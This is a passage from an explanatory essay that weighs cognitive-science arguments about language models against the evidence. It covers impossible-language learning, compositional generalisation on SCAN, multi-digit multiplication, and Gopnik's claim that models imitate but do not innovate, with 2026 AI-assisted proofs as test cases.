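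The distance between a symbol and the earlier symbols that help predict it does seem to affect how easily models learn a language. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) invented languages with only six symbols by interleaving several independent sequences, so that the nearest symbols gave no help in predicting the next one. The control languages put the same sequences end to end. In the most extreme case, even the previous eight symbols were no use, and a model had to look further back.

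GPT-2 small learned all the languages to within 1% of the best possible score, but it took longer when the useful symbols were further away. Another transformer, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, did not have this delay. The preference for nearby information may therefore come from predicting text in order, one token at a time. People also hear sentences one word at a time, so Futrell and Mahowald think the same pressure could have shaped human languages.

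### Other languages

Kallini's team altered only English. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the shuffles and the full reversal in 12 languages from four families, using about 10 million words of text with the same content in every language. In 11 of the 12, the real language was easier for GPT-2 small than any of its altered versions at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, though the difference could have been due to chance.

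When Yang and colleagues compared the languages with each other, the line between real and impossible ones was less clear. English shuffled in groups of three was easier for the models than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. But perplexity also depends on how a language builds its words and how the researchers split them into tokens, so this is only weak evidence against the models and doesn't show that Russian is less natural to learn than scrambled English.

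Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, giving 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of them, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight of the nine languages when the change swapped neighbouring words, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences or swapped the first and third words.

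Ziv and colleagues' count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and some of their changes were mild, such as swapping two words in a sentence, which leaves most of the text ordinary. They also split words into tokens differently from the earlier studies and left out a step that Kallini's team used at the start of training. They accept that such choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages should not disappear when someone changes the settings. This is a good argument against a strong preference, but it is less convincing against a weak one, which small changes in training could easily hide.

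The amount of training text matters too. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on a negation rule that depends on the number of words. When the model was trained on a small amount of text, its error was nearly twice as high as on natural language. With the larger BabyLM dataset, that gap disappeared, but the error on reversed sentences was still 26% higher. Kallini's team and Yang's team also found reversed text harder for models to learn, while Ziv's team mostly did not, so this result seems to depend on the details of training.

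### Larger models

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the one behind ChatGPT. In November 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues tested larger ones in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They took existing models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, with up to 14 billion parameters, and trained them further on Kallini's languages. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on the matching control.

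| Change | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even positions first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Ending moved four words | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

For the reversible changes, the gap shrinks from left to right and nearly disappears for the counting rule. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and that their own results are closer to Chomsky's view than Kallini's were.

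Size is only part of the explanation. The two larger models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they could already process English before the experiment began and only had to learn the rearrangement. The Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison because they come in several sizes. The gap on the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model. Most of the change in the table therefore seems to come from switching to models with far more prior training.

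The strong claim that models learn every impossible language as easily as a real one has failed. Even a model with 14 billion parameters, already trained on a large amount of text, did clearly worse on the fixed shuffle, although that language is in principle as predictable as English. These studies did not test ChatGPT or any of today's largest models, so the gap could be even smaller for them.

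### Whether the bias is a human one

Chomsky's supporters can still make the weaker claim that models may learn some languages more easily than others but don't share human preferences. Yang's team tested this with word orders less strange than shuffled words. Languages differ in how they order a phrase like "the three interesting books", and linguists have never found some of the possible orders in any language. The team rearranged such phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, and GPT-2 learned the unattested orders at least as easily as the attested ones.

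The rearranged text was even slightly easier for it than the original, probably because the researchers had applied one order without exception, while real speakers sometimes vary it. Yang's team got a more humanlike result in a second test, which measured how often each model gave the higher probability to the word order it had been trained on. Models trained on the real languages did this more reliably than models trained on the two orders that no known language uses.

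Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested single sentences instead of whole languages. They compared "a glass of cold water" with an ungrammatical version, "a glass of water cold", and a nonsensical one, "a glass of cold laptops". Across eight models, nonsense was more surprising than bad grammar. This result, like GPT-2's preference for "Snails died the old", shows that surprise alone doesn't identify a grammatical error, though the models may still detect it.

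The verdict on the weak claim is Narrowed. Models prefer languages in which related words stay close together, and human languages tend to have this property. But none of these studies shows that models prefer phrase rules to counting rules when related words are equally far apart, which is the preference Chomsky had in mind. The experiments on forming questions gave mixed evidence about it.

The evidence about humans is also less certain than the essay suggests. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the people in Musso's experiment learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Hunter's explanation is that adults can solve a simple artificial puzzle using mental abilities other than those they use for language. If so, a person's learning speed in a laboratory doesn't reveal the human bias toward possible languages either. The direct test, raising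 a child in a community that speaks an impossible language, would be unethical.

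## Applying rules to new combinations: from Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN and multiplication

Since the 1980s, some critics have argued that a neural network that seems to have learned a rule can't be counted on to apply it to combinations it never saw in training. People rarely have trouble with this. Someone who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice".

### The 1988 argument

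The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known version in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They start from the observation that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and they call this property systematicity. A traveller with a phrase book lacks it, because he could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

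Their explanation is that people make both thoughts by combining the same symbols, as with Sandy and Kim. In the networks they had in mind, a single unit might stand for a whole thought, and a network could have a unit for one of these thoughts but not the other. A network could also learn to conclude that John went to the store from a sentence about two or four people going, but not from one about three. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that gaps like these should be everywhere in networks, and that human minds don't have them.

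Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an engineer could give a network both units every time. They objected that a theory of the mind has to explain why every mind is systematic, and that connectionists (researchers who explain the mind with neural networks) had no mechanism that would ensure it. They also accepted that a network could implement a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that works on symbols. But they argued that the explanation would then lie in the symbol system, and the network would only be the hardware. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) describes this as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are not an alternative to one.

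The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a programmer could also write a symbol system whose rules cover "John loves the girl" and nothing else. A general set of rules would prevent such gaps, but where the mind gets those rules still needs explaining. The verdict on the argument itself is Untestable, because a network with gaps would support it, and a defender could say that a network without gaps was really a symbol system. The argument became a forecast only when later critics said which gaps a particular network would have.

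### Marcus and the training space

Marcus made such a forecast ten years later. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the networks then popular in psychology could not extend a rule beyond their "training space", the region of possible inputs that their examples cover. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, illustrates this with a small puzzle:

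| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Given the input 1111, people answer 1111 because they assume the rule is to copy the input. A network that Marcus trained on inputs ending in 0 generally answered 1110.

The network produces this output because each digit has its own input unit and output unit, and the training procedure, backpropagation, changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always at 0, so its connections never changed. The last output unit learned only from its own errors, which taught it to stay at 0. What the network learned about copying the other three digits therefore could not carry over to the fourth. Marcus points out that 1110 is a sound inference from the data, since no example ended in 1, but it isn't the one people draw. He also reports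 that seven-month-old infants, after listening for two minutes to sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", could tell their pattern from a different one in syllables they had not heard before.

His prediction covered only networks that spread each input over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar procedure. He did not claim that networks can never follow rules. A network that represents a whole number with one unit, instead of one unit per digit, can hardly avoid extending the copying rule to every number. For the networks he did cover, the verdict is Held, because the result follows from the equations, and a larger network of the same design would give the same answer.

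Today's language models can handle some of Marcus's examples. He trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", and it could not continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket". A current language model does this easily. Marcus's network had a separate unit for every word, so the unit for "blicket" was untrained. A language model splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, and its design lets it copy those pieces from earlier in the text. So his theorem does not settle what language models can do.

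### SCAN

Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, and Marco Baroni, a linguist then at Facebook, introduced a benchmark for the dispute, called SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It consists of 20,910 commands, written with only 13 words, that a program has to translate into sequences of actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
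| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

They trained recurrent networks from scratch on part of the set and tested them on the rest. To make the test fair, they tried 180 versions of the network, with five training runs of each. The table shows the best average score on each test.

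| Test | What the training commands left out | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The "jump" test is the closest to the dax example. The network saw "jump" by itself in about a tenth of its training steps, and saw "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of combination. It then almost always failed to carry out commands such as "jump twice". "Turn left" was much easier because the network had seen the action LTURN in other commands, such as "walk left". Lake and Baroni also found that the network's internal representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of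 any other command.

They then added some combined "jump" commands to the training set. The network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. It did learn from these examples, but a system that had the rule for "twice" wouldn't need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb. Even the network that did well on "turn left" had odd gaps. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which is the kind of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn had described.

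The scores are not a clean measure of the ability to apply rules to new combinations. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a command such as "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so the length test removed every command of that type from training. About 80% of the test commands contain one. The networks also failed partly because they stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce a sequence of the right length, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

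The "jump" test has the same ambiguity as Marcus's digits, since nothing in the training commands showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni admit their setup may be "too opaque for a computational model". A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports Dessì and Baroni's finding that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, generalised better than recurrent ones but still made mistakes with no pattern that would suggest they had mastered a rule.

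Lake and Baroni concluded that systematic generalisation was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks". They did not say it always would be, and they suggested possible remedies, including building more structure into the networks and training a network on many small learning problems with similar rules, so that it would learn how to learn them.

### How networks passed

Researchers at Google nearly solved the length test in 2022 without training a network on it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. They gave it 8 examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates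 the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order, and each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next.

On the length test this method got 99.7% right. With the same 14 translation examples but without the splitting step, the model got 16.2%, so it needed the splitting. The full method made 13 mistakes in total. In one, the model worked out that "run around right" repeats a turn and a run four times, but then tripled this to nine repetitions instead of twelve. In others it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

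This result is weaker than the score suggests, because Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every type of command. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so the prompt nearly spelled them out. The model had also been trained on a great deal of English and had presumably learned what "twice" means, while Lake and Baroni's networks had no earlier training. So the experiment shows that a network can apply rules to thousands of new combinations once it has them, which was the ability in dispute, but not that it can work out the rules for itself. The score also depended on the model, and with the same prompts an older version got 60.7% and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions got 76.0%.

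A year later, Lake and Baroni answered their own challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using the remedy they had suggested in 2017. They trained a standard network on a long series of small tasks. Each task had its own word meanings and a few examples, so memorising meanings from earlier tasks did not help. The network had to learn to work out what new words meant from the examples and to combine those words.

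They then compared people with seven models on made-up words. A model built from symbolic rules was perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, who sometimes make predictable mistakes. Ordinary networks were flexible but not systematic, and only the network with the new training was both. A New York University press release by Devitt reports that this network did as well as the human participants, and in some cases better, while GPT-4 had difficulty with the task. However, the network still failed SCAN's length test, because practice on short tasks had not taught it to produce longer sequences.

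The claim that a network without built-in symbols cannot generalise systematically has failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that the special training served as the mechanism they asked for, and that it explains human systematicity only if children get similar training. Lake and Baroni's 2017 claim about the networks of the time was correct, and so was their guess about the remedy.

### Multiplying large numbers

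In October 2023, Marcus applied his older argument to language models in *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023), a response to a paper whose title claimed that a GPT-style model could do mathematics without a calculator. The model, MathGLM, had 2 billion parameters and learned arithmetic from 50 million worked problems. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT, and its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Marcus pointed out that any pocket calculator would score 100%. In his view, MathGLM did better on problems that resembled its training examples because it had never found the general method. He wrote that a language model "never induces such an algorithm", and that no amount of data would change this.

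He was right about models that have to answer immediately. GPT-3 had already shown the same decline on addition. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models with up to about 3 billion parameters nearly 17,000 multiplication problems and let them write only the answer. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, Google's Gemma 4 E2B.

| Digits in the two numbers | Accuracy |
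|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 40% |
| 2 × 3 | 18% |
| 2 × 4 | 11.6% |
| 3 × 3 | 2.6% |
| 3 × 4 | 0.8% |

When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B made a mistake, its answer was on average only 1.1% away from the correct one. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. So the model seems to work out some facts about the answer, such as its approximate size, which is more than looking up similar problems but much less than carrying out long multiplication.

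Larger models have the same difficulty with longer numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) notes that GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter model from Meta failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds that changing the digits slightly can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the model always chooses the most probable next word. Such errors are hard to explain if the model has learned the rule for multiplication.

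One reason is that a model normally writes the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. A person working on paper starts with the rightmost column and writes down the partial results. A model that answers without writing out steps has to do all of this internally before it writes anything.

Two experiments show that the limit comes from the training rather than the type of network. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares ordinary training on multiplication problems, which failed, with a method that starts with the written steps in the training examples and gradually removes them. By the end, the model gave only the answer, and it was right every time. The researchers partly worked out how the successful network computes its answers and found that it had learned how distant digits combine, which the failed one had not. This contradicts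 the "never" in Marcus's essay, although perfect accuracy at one length doesn't show that the network would handle every length.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, only some of which showed the intermediate steps. When as few as 10% of the examples showed them, the model's most probable answer was almost always wrong. After further training with rewards for correct answers, it was always right. In some runs, though, when the pretrained model chose its words at random in proportion to their probability, it was right about as often as its training examples had shown the steps. In this small case, at least, text prediction had probably already taught the model to multiply when it wrote out the steps, and the rewards taught it to write them out every time.

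Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, depend on the same effect. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that current models did very poorly at multiplication and division without this working. Models that could write at length did better, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, which makes longer calculations impractical.

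Before Katzir did so in 2023, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people who do better with extra time and pencil and paper already know the rule and only lack memory. They thought networks could never benefit in this way, because adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network itself. But a language model can reread what it has written, so its memory can grow while the network stays the same.

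The same reasoning weakens the comparison with a calculator. In 1998 Marcus himself wrote that any finite machine, symbolic or not, can extend a rule only to a finite number of cases, so such limits can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of system. The verdict on his multiplication claim is Narrowed. The claim still holds for models that have had ordinary training and must answer long multiplications immediately.

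### Writing out long solutions

Critics moved on to reasoning models in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy collapsed completely. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help, which looked like strong evidence that they couldn't follow a rule they had been given.

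A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the larger Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits. Some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles were also impossible because the boat was too small, and the models lost marks for failing to solve them. Models did well when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves. Marcus answered that the models also failed with eight discs, even though the 255-move solution fit within the limit.

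The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The Hanoi failures are harder to interpret, because a single mistake makes the whole solution count as wrong. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the eight-disc puzzle about 77% of the time, but the ten-disc puzzle only about 36%. A sharp drop in the score therefore shows that a model applies the rule less reliably than a simple program would, which is closer to what Marcus has said all along, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the rule.

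### Who gets the credit for the calculator

Most chatbots can now multiply large numbers by running a program. Similarly, many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 came with a version that a proof-checking program had verified. Marcus wrote in his 2023 essay that "some kind of hybrid may well work", and in 2025 he argued that the success of models that run code had vindicated the symbolic approach. On this view, networks contribute intuition but need symbolic programs to guarantee correct results.

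The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen replied that the early connectionists had expected this. In 1986 Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues suggested that a person doing long multiplication mainly recognises patterns, such as that seven times eight is 56, and handles the longer problem by writing down symbols and responding to what is on the page. In this account the symbols and the procedure are largely outside the head, and the person learned to use them there. Marcus's own 1998 article supports Lampinen's history. It says in a footnote that some of the connectionists he was criticising accepted that people use rules in "deliberate, serial reasoning", of which long multiplication is a good example.

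Marcus is right about the engineering. Calculators are more reliable than neural networks at exact calculation, and developers who connected the two got better systems. If he predicted that language models would need symbolic tools to calculate dependably, his prediction has held. But a model's use of a calculator is poor evidence about how minds work, since people use calculators too, and that doesn't show that their minds work like calculators.

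Even with these tools, the network still has to put each item in its proper place, a job Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised. To find how much larger 47,323 is than 19,223, a model has to write a program that subtracts the second number from the first. If it swaps them, the calculator will return the wrong answer. The same kind of swap turns "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John".

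## Whether models can find anything new: Gopnik and imitation without innovation

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks language models could apply every rule they have learned without a mistake and still never discover anything. She made the case with two Berkeley colleagues, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They argue that debating how intelligent the models are is a mistake because it treats them as agents. They instead call the models "cultural technologies" like writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use what other people already know.

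Yiu and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between imitation and innovation. Imitation passes knowledge from one person to another and allows for some generalising. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation goes beyond anything that others have passed on. They think children and scientists innovate by acting on the world, seeing what happens and changing their beliefs when the result contradicts them. Text prediction involves none of this, so they expect language models to imitate superbly but innovate poorly. They hedge the forecast, writing that machines "may need more" than language and images to match a child, and the paper's title ends with "(Yet)".

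Gopnik took a firmer position in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), published in *Science* in March with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare a model to a market price. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all, and a model does something similar for written culture. They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in new ones. They also write that scaling won't turn models into intelligent agents. They think a future machine of some other kind might discover truths for itself, since human brains do, but that every existing system is very far from that.

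The label "cultural technology" is Untestable. Farrell and colleagues list what an intelligent agent can do, such as acting on a changing world, revising its picture of that world and setting itself new goals. But they put any machine with these abilities in a separate, hypothetical class, so nothing a large model did would count against the label. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their article, calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The thesis also includes claims about what models can and can't do, and researchers can check those.

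### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models could improvise a tool. In each problem the usual tool is missing, and the participant has three other objects to choose from. In one example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, and the objects are a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler goes with a compass but won't help, the teapot looks nothing like a compass but has a round bottom that can be traced, and the stove is irrelevant. In the innovation half of the study, participants choose an object for the job, and the right answer is the teapot. In the imitation half, they say which of the same objects goes best with a compass, and the right answer is the ruler.

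Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. They gave five language models the same questions as text. Some models changed their answers when the objects came in a different order, so every model answered each question six times, once for each possible order. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object would do the job? |
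|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Google's FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at improvising than at matching, while the adults did better. At improvising, text-davinci-003 did far worse than chance, which is consistent with it choosing the object most often mentioned alongside the missing tool. Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation.

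GPT-4's score of 75.9% is a problem for that conclusion. OpenAI released the model less than four months after text-davinci-003. It scored nine points below the children, a gap that chance could explain given the standard errors, and 20 points below the adults, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because it had also trained on images or because of human feedback. Either way, it is the kind of system their argument was about, since they describe human feedback as arguably another form of cultural transmission.

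An earlier version of the paper, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), has no results for GPT-4 but includes a test of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It drew familiar tools in use reasonably well but could not draw a sensible picture when the caption named an unusual tool. This is weak evidence about innovation, because the image generators of the time often misplaced objects in any unfamiliar scene, the fault that Alexander and Vitor bet on.

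The verdict on the tool-choice claim is Narrowed. The claim was true of most models in early 2023, but the best ones already performed nearly as well as small children, and only the comparison with adults still clearly supports it.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, models repeatedly settled open questions in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. They could not have done this if they could only pass on what people already know.

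In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős and open since 1946, concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. In Gopnik's terms, the AI's technique was an innovation that people then imitated.

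On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof is 166 pages long and that the computing cost $15 million or more. An OpenAI model verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

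The proof builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University disputes OpenAI's account of the role that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic played. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about it that month.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of them. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven.

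One of the 372 papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems, no efficient program can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods (assuming, as most experts do, that P and NP differ). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but she also wrote that its proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes specialists had been using.

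On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a strict limit on how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a simple estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. People could not read all of that in any reasonable time, so confidence in it depends on how they checked it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

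- Experts in number theory and in Lean had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in the library.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

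Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge contributed to the mathematics too. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* passage in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for Anthropic, but he had little reason to play down his own part in solving such a famous problem.

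These results came quickly. In the middle of 2025, as the blogger djbinder notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the headline news was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By the start of December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Most of OpenAI's 372 October results were general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%). This matters because a long, unimaginative search can sometimes find a counterexample but cannot prove that something holds in every case.

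The claim that models only pass on existing knowledge is rated Failed. It covered chatbots as well as pure language models, since Yiu and colleagues wrote that systems "such as ChatGPT" "are not innovators themselves". The 2026 results are weaker evidence about text prediction alone, because the models' developers also used other kinds of training.

### Whether a proof counts as innovation

A defender could reply that the models were recombining what mathematicians had already written. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives direct evidence of this in a comment for Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Two of OpenAI's October solutions used the trick, along with two papers based on it, on problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Farrell and colleagues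 had expected something like this, suggesting that models might help people find "unprecedented connections" across human knowledge.

But Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and he repeated a saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and uses them again and again. If reusing a trick in an unexpected place is imitation, much of human mathematics is imitation too. Recombination also explains some results less well than others. Moshkovitz did not recognise the code in the Unique Games proof. Another October paper settled a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected, so the model was not repeating their opinion.

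A better defence rests on how Yiu and colleagues define innovation. In one place they write that it produces new knowledge "through contact with a changing world". By that definition no proof is an innovation, because a proof follows from axioms and can be checked without looking at the world. But the same definition would exclude Riemann's pure mathematics. Elsewhere they define innovation as the ability to create, evaluate and improve on existing knowledge, which the 2026 proofs clearly demonstrate. They treat these as the same ability, but mathematics shows that a system can have the second without much of the first.

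The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) raised a related doubt in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He argued that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in "a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the system's design, training or failure rate, or whether it used Lean during the search or only at the end.

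The last of these matters for Gopnik's thesis because a system that proposes a step, sees the checker reject it and tries something else is getting corrections from outside its training text, a little like a child testing a toy. Yiu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning systems, which learn from the results of their actions, may come closer to finding truths than text predictors do. If that is how OpenAI's model succeeded, their explanation of what text prediction lacks could be right even though their forecast about chatbots was wrong. Marcus's point doesn't make the theorems any less new, but it is a fair warning about other fields, since a chemist or historian has no program that can immediately check whether an idea is correct.

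According to Marcus's *Two dire warnings* (2026), Tao drew a different distinction in September, between solving puzzles and coming up with new insights. The May result partly answers his worry, since other mathematicians could use its technique within a week. But the worry still applies to many later results. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far, and the Riemann proof came as millions of lines of code. If an insight is something people can understand and build on, they still have to extract it from these proofs.

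### Learning by trying things out

Gopnik's team has also studied how children discover causes, using a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The player has to work out which blocks are blickets. In some versions a single blicket sets off the machine, and in others it takes a combination. If the red and blue blocks work together but neither works alone, for example, a child should conclude that this machine needs a pair and then test other pairs. The machine and the word "blicket" are both invented, so nobody can get the answer from what other people have said.

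Children as young as four explored the machine without instruction, worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to make it go. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's data in words to language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. They reported, for example, that the machine lit up with the blue and red blocks on it, and asked questions like "Is the red one a blicket?" The models did not produce the right general rules. Two standard reinforcement learning programs, which learn by acting, were also extremely limited compared with the children, even after training on every possible rule.

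The experiment doesn't quite test exploration in language models, because the models never chose which blocks to try. They read a record of what children had done, so their failure shows poor reasoning from evidence, not whether they could have collected better evidence themselves. Proofs don't show this either, because a mathematician can derive them from axioms without the experiments needed to find out which blocks set off an unfamiliar machine.

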